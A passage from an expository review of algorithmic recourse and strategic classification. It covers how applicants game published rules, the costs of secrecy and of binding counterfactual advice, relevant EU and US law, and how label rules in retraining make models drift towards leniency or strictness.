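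More seriously, a model can be stable because its predictions cause the outcomes they describe. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes a stable predictor as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal using the data it induces. This offers little reassurance if the predictions are harmful. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The prediction would match the hospital's records, so retraining on them would not correct it. Similarly, a lender's explanation could be accurate even if the lender's own interest rates caused many of the predicted defaults.

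Researchers disagree about whether institutions should counteract such effects or use them for good ends. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on the subject, report that Khosrowi rejects both positions. Counteracting the effects may give up benefits, such as a warning that prevents an illness, while using them may let a modeller's values undermine the model's credibility.

Retraining to a stable point also does not in itself make a model fairer, since it minimises the average error. Suppose wealthier applicants can pay to inflate a feature and poorer ones cannot. The retrained model gives the feature less weight for everyone, so a poor applicant who really earned a high value receives less credit for it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe several studies in which a model met a fairness standard in training but could fail it after the population responded.

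*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) examines policies that, before deployment, efficiently balance the decision-maker's losses against those of the people it judges. After people respond, a different policy can be better for one side and no worse for the other. The paper analyzes a single round and leaves the connection with stable models to future work.

Theory offers some evidence that an equilibrium can be designed to be fair. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) presents a two-stage method that gives different groups the same rates of correct and mistaken decisions once people have responded, even if the groups began with very different costs. It does this by giving the groups different incentives, which is itself a form of unequal treatment.

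## The views that explanations should be limited, or made binding

An institution could also keep retraining its model in the same way but change what it tells people. Some people want it to explain less so that fewer applicants change the features its model uses, mainly because they want its decisions to stay accurate. Others think the institution should also stand by what it has said, and want it to guarantee its advice so that applicants can rely on an explanation even after the model has changed.

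### The argument from gaming

*Strategic Classification* gives the example of a school whose data show that children do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses this fact in admissions and parents find out, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books then becomes a poor predictor of how well a child will do.

The paper treats this situation as a game in which the institution moves first by publishing a rule. Each applicant then makes the easiest change that would get her accepted, as long as acceptance is worth the effort to her. The institution wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes when it chooses its rule.

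Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well at the school and other children do not. A book costs £10, and a place is worth slightly more than £500 to every family, so a family will buy up to 50 books to get in. If the school requires 100 books, it admits every family that started with 50 or more. If it requires 150, it admits exactly the families that started with at least 100, even though everyone knows the rule.

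The school therefore doesn't need secrecy, and the paper proves that this result holds more widely. An institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal public rule when the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with the price of extra books. For some other kinds of cost, no efficient method exists, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard even to find a rule that is only better than its close alternatives. *Strategic Classification* accepts that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accurate decisions. But these hardness results concern the worst cases and do not show that a secret rule would do better.

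### How recourse can increase errors

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) makes a case against recourse that applies even when nobody games the model. It compares a model's error rate before and after rejected people follow the model's advice. In the paper's main setting, the advice takes people exactly to the decision boundary, where they have a 50% chance of a good outcome. The paper considers two extreme responses. In the "compliant" case, a borrower who follows the advice becomes as likely to repay as anyone else with her new features. In the "defiant" case, her features change but her chance of repaying does not.

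Their main theorem concerns the most accurate possible model. Let b be the share of the population that the model rejects and that then follows the advice. Let g be the share that does so but would have repaid anyway. The error rate rises by

b/2 − g in the compliant case, and b − 2g in the defiant case.

An accurate model rejects people only if they are more likely to default than to repay, so g is less than half of b and both increases are positive. If 100 rejected people each have a 10% chance of repaying, rejecting them all produces 10 mistakes. Accepting them all after they follow the advice produces 50 mistakes in the compliant case and 90 in the defiant case. In an example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, Fokkema and colleagues calculate that recourse raises the error rate from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

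In the compliant case, the lender makes more mistakes because it now faces an even mix of good and bad borrowers, who are harder to tell apart, but it loses no money. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses, so the 50 repaid loans offset the 50 defaults, and the lender does no worse than if it had rejected everyone. However, 50 people default on loans they would not otherwise have received. In the defiant case, the lender makes 10 good loans and 90 bad ones, so it loses money.

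The theorem also assumes that advice moves people only as far as the decision boundary. If the 100 people had instead followed advice that gave each a 95% chance of repaying, the target in König and colleagues' experiments, mistakes would have fallen from 10 to 5. Fokkema and colleagues reply that most methods, including those that aim for realistic or robust advice, do not check the chance of a good outcome and so would avoid the problem only by luck.

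They tested the compliant case with ten types of model on three artificial data sets. On two of them, the error rate rose for every model. On the data set with two bell-shaped groups, for example, it rose from 12–16% to 29–40%. On the third data set, a ring of points inside another ring, the error rate of a logistic regression fell from 52% to 36%. Its straight boundary fitted the rings so badly that the advice moved many people to places where a good outcome was likely.

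The researchers also ran tests on census, home equity loan and credit data, with three ways of generating advice. Nobody in these data sets had followed any advice, so the researchers used another model to estimate how following it would have affected people's outcomes. On the census data, the average error rate rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and method. With Wachter and colleagues' method, it rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for a model built from many decision trees. For another simple model, it rose from 18% to 76%. The theorem alone can't explain that increase, because people on a correctly placed boundary have good outcomes half the time. That model's boundary was probably in the wrong place. Results on the credit data varied too much to show a direction.

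### How institutions might respond to recourse

Fokkema and colleagues also consider a lender that knows in advance it will have to offer recourse. Such a lender has a reason to do what the school did and raise its requirement by as much as it expects applicants to improve their features. It then accepts the same people it would have accepted without recourse.

If the changes are only gaming, the error rate also stays the same. Recourse makes applicants work for a decision they would have received anyway, and the lender pays to run the scheme. If the changes are real improvements, the same people get loans, but some of them must first reduce their risk of default. The error rate should then usually fall, and this is the only case in which recourse has a benefit under the theory. These results assume that the lender can predict who will respond and adjust its rule to offset the response exactly.

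Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use unless it is nearly always beneficial. Few policies would pass that test, and their own results suggest the milder remedy of recommending changes that take people well past the point of greatest uncertainty. They also mention explanations that help people contest a wrong decision. Contesting a decision doesn't require people to change their behaviour, so these explanations would do little to shift the data.

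### Whether secrecy stops people from responding

Keeping a rule secret prevents gaming only if people cannot work it out, and they often try. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In Germany, campaigners collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites this campaign as evidence that secrecy leads people to learn the rule and then game what they have learned.

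Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the institution's error rate when applicants have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. They assume the institution has already raised its requirement to allow for gaming by well-informed applicants. The difference in error rates can be large even when applicants guess the rule almost correctly.

Suppose the school keeps its requirement of 150 books secret, and families conclude from their friends' results that it is 145. The true rule and the guess differ only for homes with 145 to 149 books. But every family that starts with 95 to 144 books now buys just enough to reach 145. The school rejects all of them, along with the families that already had 145 to 149 and saw no need for more, so it turns away every qualified family that started with fewer than 150 books. A guess of 155 would do less harm, because only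 families with 100 to 104 books would wrongly think they could not get a place.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes in this way is more than twice the institution's error rate with informed applicants. Below that level, wrong guesses can help the institution by keeping unqualified people out.

They simulated the effect with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, treating the site's risk ratings as correct. An ordinary model was 84% accurate when nobody changed their features. A model that allowed for gaming was almost as accurate even when everyone knew the rule. Its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when each applicant had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, and still about 4 points lower when applicants could see 4,096 results. When applicants saw only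 a few results, the lender wrongly rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

Secrecy also favours people with better information. Ghalme and colleagues used the social network in Prosper's records and let each simulated applicant learn from people up to two links away. One woman would have received a loan with her original features. Because the lender had rejected nearly everyone she knew, she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was turned down. The researchers simulated the applicants' guesses and responses, so the study does not show how well actual borrowers infer a lender's rule.

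### What defences against gaming cost qualified applicants

Raising the requirement in a public rule also harms qualified people. When the school asks for 150 books instead of 100, a qualified family with 100 has to spend £500 on books it doesn't want. Milli and colleagues call the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted the "social burden". They prove that this burden must rise if an institution raises its threshold to counter gaming and make its decisions more accurate. The most accurate threshold is also the most burdensome one that an institution would have reason to choose. They therefore recommend considering thresholds between this one and the threshold that would be best if nobody gamed the model.

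The burden may also fall unequally. Suppose some families far from a bookshop pay £20 a book and can afford only 25 extra books. The school then rejects those that started with 100 to 124, although they are as qualified as their neighbours. Milli and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the threshold never narrows the gap in burden and generally widens it.

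The gap can also widen when raising a score takes everyone the same effort, if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. The researchers found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers assumed that each extra point takes the same effort. Under that assumption, every increase in the threshold widened the gap.

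Another drawback of partial explanations is that the institution decides which part to reveal. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender can offer loans at several interest rates, so it has to choose which rate its advice should aim for. It might choose the rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that she could have qualified for a cheaper loan. They suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. But they also see why firms hold back, since offering many alternative counterfactuals, or a tool that lets people try out changes, could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model.

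### Advice as a promise

If people will respond to a rule whether or not the institution explains it, the institution could at least take responsibility for its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggested that institutions "could contractually agree" to give an applicant the result she wanted if she met the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Barocas and colleagues attribute to them the stronger view that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the institution must keep even if its model changes. Barocas and colleagues do not endorse this view, but they take it as a recognition that advice that takes a long time to follow may be useless without a guarantee.

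Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explain why reliability matters so much to the applicant. People often pursue a goal through a chain of steps, such as training for a certificate that leads to a better job, and each step is worth taking only if the next one is likely to follow. When a lender rejects someone who needs a car to get to work, she loses more than the loan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore distinguish reversing a single decision from knowing that one could reverse harmful decisions in a range of possible circumstances. They argue that only the second gives people good reason to trust institutions and make long-term plans.

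By this standard, advice that works only if the model stays the same is a poor basis for a plan. But this does not show that all advice should be binding, because a reliable appeal process, or new advice that accounts for what the applicant has already done, might also give her the security she needs.

A promise also needs careful terms. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change in some features while all the others stay constant, but the others rarely do stay constant over a year or two. Suppose a lender promises an applicant a loan if she raises her income to £45,000, and she does so but misses payments on another debt in the meantime. The counterfactual, read literally, no longer covers her. If the lender instead kept the old model for her, as Wachter and colleagues also suggested, it could score her whole new record, including the missed payments. The time limit also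 has to give the applicant long enough to follow the advice, and six months is too short for someone who has been told to get a degree.

A less demanding alternative is to date each explanation and warn people about planned updates. A lender might write that its explanation describes the model in use in March and that it expects to replace that model in September. An applicant could then choose a change that she can finish in time. This would make the explanation less misleading, but she would still bear the whole risk that the new model rejects her.

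### Who pays when a promise rewards gaming

A promise moves that risk to the institution, and how much the institution loses or gains depends on the advice. Suppose the company in the hiring example promises to invite anyone who raises her coding activity within a year. As before, 450 of the 600 quiet applicants run the script, and only 90 of those 450 are skilled. The company's threshold is 50%, so it must lose as much by inviting an unskilled person as it gains by inviting a skilled one. If each skilled person counts as +1 and each unskilled person as −1, the company loses 270 by keeping the promise (90 − 360 = −270). If the same 450 people had taken the demanding programming course instead, 360 of them would be skilled, and the company would gain 270.

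The immediate loss therefore falls on the institution, which may pass it on. For example, a lender might earn £1,000 on each repaid loan and lose £4,000 on each default, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It promises loans to people who change an effect feature, and 100 do so, although each still has only a 60% chance of repaying. If 60 repay and 40 default, the lender earns £60,000 and loses £160,000. To recover the £100,000 difference, it could charge 1,000 other borrowers an extra £100 each. The 40 people who default also suffer, because they took on debts they could not repay.

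Without a promise from the lender, people who followed the advice would have lost the effort they put in, which is often small for a change to an effect feature. In such cases, a promise protects people from a minor loss but imposes a larger one on the lender and its other customers. It also makes gaming safer for applicants, so more of them may try it.

A promise is easier to justify when the advice is to change a cause of repayment. The applicant may have spent years on a degree, and honouring the promise costs the institution little if she is now qualified. An accurate model should accept her even without a promise, as König and colleagues argue, but the institution may raise its threshold, or a recession may make people with her features less likely to repay. A promise still protects her in those cases, and the institution bears the cost of a change she could not have foreseen.

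Binding advice would also give institutions a reason to find out which features are causes, since they would bear the losses from recommending the wrong ones. But they might instead set short deadlines, demand much larger changes, or give no advice unless the law required it.

### What the law requires

American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. According to Barocas and colleagues, lenders must give the actual principal reasons and may not leave any of them out. The duty concerns a decision already made, so a lender can meet it without saying what would lead to acceptance, and an accurate notice remains lawful when the lender retrains its model. If the lender rejects the applicant again, it must give reasons for the new decision.

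In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this did not amount to a binding right to have an individual decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might, and that is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling concerns how Dun & Bradstreet reached its past assessment and does not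 guarantee the result of a future one.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based on a high-risk system of most kinds listed in Annex III of the Act, including many used in lending, hiring and admissions. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment moved the main compliance deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays Article 86, which is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but applies only to those systems.

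None of these rules requires an explanation to stay true after a model update, or an institution to accept an applicant who has followed it. An applicant who wants that protection would need a separate commitment from the institution, such as the contract Wachter and colleagues proposed.

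## Which labels the retrained model learns from

A promise protects the applicant, but the institution still has to decide which label to record for her, and the next model learns from those labels. A company that invites someone may need months to find out whether she is skilled. Until then, it has to leave her label blank or fill it in by some rule. Researchers who simulate this retraining loop also have to choose a rule, and their choices largely explain why some find that models become more lenient when people follow advice, while others find that models become stricter.

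Suppose again that half of the 600 quiet applicants in the hiring example run the activity script. The active group then has 700 members. Of the original 400, 320 are skilled, and of the 300 script users, 60 are skilled.

| What the company records about the 300 script users | Skilled share of the active group in its records | Decision on active applicants after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each one is really skilled | 54% | Accept |
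| All are skilled | 89% | Accept |
| All are unskilled, because it once rejected them | 46% | Reject |
| Nothing until it knows more | 80% | Accept |

People behave the same way in every row. With true labels, the active group's score falls 26 points from the original 80%. If the company records every script user as skilled, the score rises 9 points, so the company trusts activity more even though it has become less informative. If the company keeps the label "unskilled" from the first rejection, it turns away the whole group, including 320 skilled people who never needed advice.

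König et al. assume that the company learns everyone's true outcome, as in the top row. Altmeyer et al. and Liu et al. make other assumptions, and their models drift in opposite directions.

### When everyone who follows advice counts as qualified

Altmeyer and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of advice and retraining. In each round, 5% of the people in the rejected class received advice and followed it exactly. The researchers recorded these people as having a good outcome from then on and trained the model further on the changed data. Nobody joined or left the population, and most of the rejected class had followed advice by the end.

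They compared five methods of generating advice, including Wachter and colleagues' method. Another, DiCE, produces several different suggestions, and the simulation picked one at random. A greedy method looks for changes that make the model's prediction of a good outcome as certain as possible. REVISE and CLUE search within a compressed description of the data learned by a separate model, so that the recommended features resemble those of real cases.

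The researchers used four artificial data sets with 1,000 cases each and samples of 5,000 cases from three real ones. Two of the real data sets concern credit, and the third concerns house prices in Californian districts. Districts cannot act on advice, so the third data set tests only how the methods behave on realistic numbers. For each data set, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a group of five neural networks.

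The data and the models changed significantly in most of the experiments. The researchers measured the models' F-score, which combines the share of accepted people who have good outcomes with the share of people with good outcomes who are accepted. They used a sample set aside at the start, so a fall means that the retrained model was worse at judging people who had never followed advice. On artificial data with overlapping classes, even the least harmful methods, REVISE and CLUE, lowered the F-score by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The original and final models disagreed about nearly 25% of people at most. On real data about credit card defaults, the largest average fall in F-score was more than 10 points.

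The damage was smaller when the classes were easy to tell apart. On one artificial data set, a straight line could separate the two classes completely, and the F-score hardly changed even though the model did. Linear models generally changed the most. REVISE and CLUE limited the changes to the model on the artificial data but not on the real data, perhaps because the real data was harder to describe with the separate model.

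The rule for labels explains why such a model would become more lenient. Advice from Wachter and colleagues' method takes people just past the decision boundary, where about half of the existing cases have good outcomes. Suppose 100 people are already there, 50 with good outcomes, and 100 people who followed advice join them. If the lender records all the newcomers as good, the recorded share rises to 150 out of 200, or 75%. Retraining then moves the model's 50% line further into the region it used to reject. The next people to receive advice have less far to go, and recording them as good moves the line again.

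With other labels, the boundary would not move this way. In Fokkema and colleagues' compliant case, half of the newcomers would repay, so the share who repay would stay at 50%. In their defiant case, fewer than half would repay, and the boundary would move against applicants.

Altmeyer and colleagues use a linear model and Wachter and colleagues' method to illustrate the drift towards leniency. This illustration is their main evidence that models become more lenient, because the measures in their main experiments show only how much a model changed. They compare the drift to a bank that ends up lending to more people, with borrowers who are less creditworthy on average and more likely to default. They also imagine a university that admits more students, sees that more of them are likely to fail, and stops offering advice.

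These examples do not fully match the simulation, in which nobody who follows advice ever gets a bad label. A real bank would eventually record the defaults, and its next model would learn from them. The bank would keep becoming more lenient only if its records stayed wrong or if nearly all the borrowers who followed advice repaid. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about labels may be too simple.

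### Adding the cost to other people

Altmeyer and colleagues treat the change in the model as an external cost, which economists define as a cost that one person's decision imposes on others. Someone who takes the cheapest route to acceptance may alter the model for people who never received advice, and may leave the bank with a less accurate one. The researchers therefore add a term to the usual search for advice:

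minimise loss(h(x′)) + λ₁ · cost(x, x′) + λ₂ · external cost(x′).

The loss is high when the model gives the new features x′ a low score. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the applicant's effort and the effect on everyone else count in the search.

They tested three remedies. The simplest is to aim for a higher score, such as 90% instead of 50%, which keeps people away from the boundary where outcomes are most uncertain. This can fail if the model is overconfident, because it may give high scores to combinations of features unlike any in its training data.

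ClaPROAR's external cost is the current model's error on the applicant's new record, assuming that record has a good label. The method favours advice that keeps this error small, so the new record should change the model little when it is retrained. The third remedy, the gravitational penalty, grows with the distance between the applicant's new features and the average features of people with good outcomes, so the advice moves her towards a typical successful case.

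On the artificial data with overlapping classes, all three remedies reduced the changes to both the data and the model. They did at least as well as REVISE and CLUE, and better with the simpler models. Combining the remedies with the kind of search REVISE and CLUE use reduced the changes further, sometimes until they were no longer statistically significant. On artificial data with one class in a ring around the other, the remedies had little to correct because the advice had not made the neural networks significantly less accurate. On real data, ClaPROAR limited the fall in the F-score for the housing data and one of the credit data sets, but the benefits were less clear overall. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that this may be because a smaller share of people had followed advice in those simulations.

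All three remedies lead people to feature values for which a good label is already plausible. This reduces the conflict between their labels and the older data, and may lead them to make more substantial improvements, as Altmeyer and colleagues hope. But the simulation would give the same results if people had only imitated typical successful applicants, because their labels do not depend on how they changed their features. The remedies also require more effort from applicants, and the researchers do not settle how much more would be fair.

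### When the model ranks people for a fixed number of places

Liu and colleagues assume that the institution can accept only k people. In each round, some of the rejected people follow advice. The current model then scores everyone. The k people with the highest scores receive a positive label, and the others receive a negative one. The next model learns from these labels, which don't take into account whether anyone is actually skilled or creditworthy.

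Suppose ten people apply for five places, and the model's top five scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. Two rejected applicants follow advice and raise their scores to 0.65. They take the last two places, and the people with scores of 0.60 and 0.55 receive negative labels. The old cut-off of 0.5 gets two of the new labels wrong, while a cut-off of 0.62 gets them all right.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version for logistic models. A stricter model can fit the new labels more accurately if and only if at least one person who followed advice has moved into the top k. Accuracy here means agreement with the old model's ranking, so the stricter model may be no better at identifying skilled people.

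Their other results concern the usual training objective for such models. If someone improves her features but still misses the top k, the next model learns from her record that the higher values are not enough, and scores fall. Reducing the number of places has the same effect, even if nobody follows advice. When someone who followed advice displaces another person, scores can rise or fall. For example, they tend to rise if the displaced person had a much lower value on the improved feature. Liu and colleagues therefore do not prove that the standard always rises.

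The paper's simulations used a logistic regression and a neural network on one artificial data set and two credit data sets. Each round had enough places for half of its people, who came partly from the previous round and partly from the original population. The simulations tracked the standard for acceptance with a separate test sample from the original population. At first, the models generally accepted more than a third of this sample. After a few rounds, they accepted almost no one in most settings. The main exception was the neural network on the artificial data, which still accepted up to about a fifth of the sample.

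The institution still filled its places, but with people who had adapted to earlier models. A new applicant who resembled a typical original applicant had almost no chance. Liu and colleagues compare this to a barrier to entry in economics, where existing competitors make it harder for new ones to succeed. They varied the share of rejected people who followed advice between 20% and 70%. The pattern persisted, and it was stronger when more people followed the advice.

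Some of this increase comes from competition alone. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that when the number of places is fixed, the score needed for acceptance can rise even if the scoring model never changes. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the result of the competition then determines the training labels, so an applicant who narrowly missed a place receives the same label as one who was never close.

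### Choosing a more varied group and slowing the model's changes

Liu and colleagues propose two remedies. Fair-top-k changes who receives a positive label. It takes the people whom the model would accept and draws k of them by a weighted lottery. The weight is

1 / (density of similar people) + κ · score,

so a person has a better chance if few others have similar features. The researchers set κ at 0.0001, which probably made unusual features count for much more than a high score. They also removed some of the high-scoring people who lost the lottery from the training data, because their negative labels would confuse the next model.

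Dynamic continual learning changes how the model trains. Continual learning is a family of methods that stop a model from forgetting what it learned from earlier data. The version here adds a penalty to the usual loss:

τ · (sum over all weights of Ω · (new weight − old weight)²).

Ω is larger for weights that were important in earlier rounds, so the model can change unimportant weights more freely. Liu and colleagues consider only the last few rounds and give more recent ones more influence. They also divide τ by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different the accepted and rejected groups were in the previous round. When the groups become hard to tell apart, this number falls and the penalty grows, which prevents the model from changing sharply in response to confusing data.

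The table gives the average recourse cost and the share of people the next model rejected after they followed advice. The costs are in arbitrary units, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Data and model | Ordinary top-k | Top-k with dynamic continual learning | Fair-top-k | Fair-top-k with dynamic continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, logistic | 0.60, 32% fail | 0.38, 33% fail | 0.19, 39% fail | 0.15, 41% fail |
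| Artificial, neural network | 1.46, 65% fail | 0.55, 54% fail | 1.05, 52% fail | 0.61, 53% fail |
| Credit, logistic | 0.98, 34% fail | 0.56, 30% fail | 0.48, 43% fail | 0.42, 43% fail |
| Credit, neural network | 1.24, 46% fail | 1.02, 43% fail | 1.33, 45% fail | 0.26, 47% fail |
| Credit card defaults, logistic | 0.75, 31% fail | 0.42, 38% fail | 0.23, 45% fail | 0.18, 45% fail |
| Credit card defaults, neural network | 1.22, 49% fail | 0.54, 61% fail | 1.43, 46% fail | 0.40, 58% fail |

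Fair-top-k slowed the rise in the standard and made advice much easier to follow for the logistic models, but it made the advice less reliable on all three data sets. On the artificial data, the failure rate rose from 32% to 39%. For the neural networks, advice failed somewhat less often, but it became harder to follow on both credit data sets unless fair-top-k was combined with dynamic continual learning.

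Liu and colleagues attribute the extra failures to a familiar trade-off, in which lower-cost advice is less likely to last. The lottery may also contribute, because people who follow the same advice end up with similar features and so have a lower chance of a positive label. For the logistic model on the artificial data, the average cost per success fell from 0.88 (0.60/0.68) to 0.31 (0.19/0.61), which is attractive to someone who can try again. A person with only one chance might prefer the higher-cost advice because it succeeded more often.

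When there was room for fewer than about 30% of applicants, the standard rose under every method, including both remedies, and the models' accuracy was low.

### When the model labels its own applicants without a limit

Liu and colleagues' models become stricter because places are limited. Without a limit, a model that learns from its own decisions can become more lenient. Xie and Zhang (2024) show this in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, using the example of a college that admits students each year. Applicants adapt to the previous year's model, and the college labels most of them with its latest model. It also adds a few hand-labelled cases, drawn from the population before anyone adapted.

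In their illustration, a college starts with four records, two of them positive. Four applicants adapt, and three are now qualified, but the model labels all four positive. The college adds these four records and two labelled by hand, one positive and one negative. Seven of its ten records are now positive, so the next model accepts a larger share of applicants.

Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round under their assumptions. If there are few enough hand-labelled cases relative to model-labelled ones, the model eventually accepts everyone, even though they assume that every change applicants make is a real improvement. Under some further conditions, the share of applicants who are truly qualified falls after the first round of adaptation, because a more lenient model gives them less reason to improve. In simulations with 2,000 model-labelled cases for every 100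 hand-labelled ones, the acceptance rate rose and the share of truly qualified applicants fell, including on data generated from German credit records.

In the hiring example, the limit on places lowers the active group's score. Before the advice, a company that used its own decisions as labels would record all 400 active applicants as positive. When 300 script users join them, a company without a limit records all 700 as positive, and the group's score stays at 100%. A company with 400 places that draws lots among the 700 records only 57% of them as positive. If all the quiet applicants run the script, this share drops to 40%, and the next model rejects the whole group.

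Xie and Zhang's remedy is to assign labels at random according to the model's scores, so a person with a score of 80% has an 80% chance of receiving a positive label. This stops the acceptance rate from climbing, but it makes the model repeat its earlier estimates. In the hiring example, about 240 of the 300 script users would receive positive labels, and the company's records would still show 80% of the active group (560 out of 700) as skilled, although only 54% are. The remedy suits Xie and Zhang's setting, in which people with the same features are always equally likely to be qualified, but that assumption fails when people game the model. The remedy also preserves any bias in the hand-made labels, so a group that the labellers underrate remains at a disadvantage.

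Training on a model's own output can cause harm even if nobody adapts. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained sequences of classifiers, each on labels predicted by the one before. Accuracy and fairness could decline within a few generations, because each model was trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct labels. In an experiment on photographs of faces that also replaced real images with generated ones, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data.

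### What lenders and employers can observe

A lender can label the people it accepts by whether they repay, but it has no repayment record for the people it rejects, so none of these rules fully describes its labels.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this problem: 39,579 loans that the online lender Monedo approved in the usual way, 18,047 rejected applications, and 1,967 loans it approved at random. The share of bad loans was 39% among the usual approvals and 66% among the random ones. A lender that judged all its applicants by the ones it had accepted in the usual way would therefore greatly underestimate their risk.

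Kozodoi and colleagues also compared ways of labelling the rejected applicants. Labelling them all as bad, a simple technique that they describe as popular in credit scoring, worked worst. A model trained only on accepted applicants ranked a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one 80% of the time. Adding the rejected applicants with bad labels lowered this to 67%. Liu and colleagues' rule resembles this technique, since it gives everyone without a place a negative label. Some lenders may therefore use a similar rule, even though it makes their models worse. Nobody in Kozodoi and colleagues' data had followed advice, so their results do not show which way advice would move the model.

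A company that trains its model on which applicants it invited to interview in the past is also close to Liu and colleagues' simulation if it can interview only a limited number of people, and to Xie and Zhang's if it has no such limit. Training on past invitations is tempting because the company never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. A company that trains on the later performance of the people it hired is more like the lender.

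Because outcomes are delayed, retraining can make a model more lenient at first and stricter later. Suppose a lender accepts people who have followed its advice and retrains six months later, when hardly any of them have had time to default. If the lender counts every loan that is still being repaid as good, its records resemble those in Altmeyer and colleagues' simulation, and the next model becomes more lenient. If many of these borrowers later default, a subsequent model becomes stricter. An explanation given in the lenient period could then no longer hold, even though people's behaviour had not changed. A lender that left recent loans out of the data would avoid the initial shift towards leniency, but it would learn about the effects of its advice later.

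Seeing outcomes only for accepted people can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose so many quiet applicants run the script that a company with true labels rejects the active group, and the script users then give up. Active applicants again have an 80% chance of being skilled, but the company no longer invites them, so it can't find out. Repeated risk minimisation would correct the mistake, because it assumes the company sees outcomes for everyone.

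### Accepting people in order to learn about them

An institution can escape this trap by accepting some people whom its model would reject. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies a lender or employer that learns only from the people it accepts and whose applicants game its rule. The name refers to a taster who can tell whether an apple is good only by eating it.

One of their methods accepts everyone for a trial period. Applicants then have no reason to change their features, so the institution sees unaltered records together with true outcomes. It uses these to choose a rule that accounts for later gaming. Another method learns while making decisions, but only from people whose features cannot have been altered. In their basic model, people who game the rule do just enough to reach the boundary, so anyone well past it must have started there. Under both methods,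 the average loss per applicant eventually comes close to that of the best rule for applicants who report honestly. The second method can need a very large number of applicants when there are many features.

A trial period could lead to a large loss. If a skilled invitee again counts as +1 and an unskilled one as −1, inviting the 400 active applicants before anyone runs the script gains 240, while inviting all 1,000 loses 120. Inviting a random 30 of the 600 quiet applicants would lose only about 18, since about 6 would be skilled and 24 unskilled. But the other applicants would still have a reason to run the script, so their records would not stay unaltered as they would in a full trial. In lending, the borrowers who default would bear part of the loss.

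Larger samples of ordinary decisions cannot replace these random acceptances. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom decision-makers always reject never appear in the labelled data. A loan officer may also act on something missing from the records, such as a suspicion that an applicant has opened dummy accounts. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers about how well a model would perform. For exact answers, it assumes that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to be accepted whatever their true outcome, and that everyone has some chance of acceptance.

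### What data would settle the direction of drift

Comparing the simulations' results does not isolate the effect of the label rules, because the simulations also differ in other ways. Altmeyer and colleagues follow a closed population with no limit on acceptances, while Liu and colleagues add people from the original population in every round and accept a fixed number. The hiring example changes only the labels, but its numbers are invented.

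In a better test, an institution would record what advice each person received, whether she followed it, her features before and after, and which model evaluated her. It would then accept a random sample of people who had followed advice and another of people who had the same features without advice, and compare the two groups' outcomes.

An accurate model should lower its score for a set of features if people who followed advice did worse than others with those features, and raise it if they did better. If there was no difference, the advice is no reason to change the score. The researchers could also retrain the model on the same records under each label rule and measure how far each rule moves it from the model trained on true outcomes.

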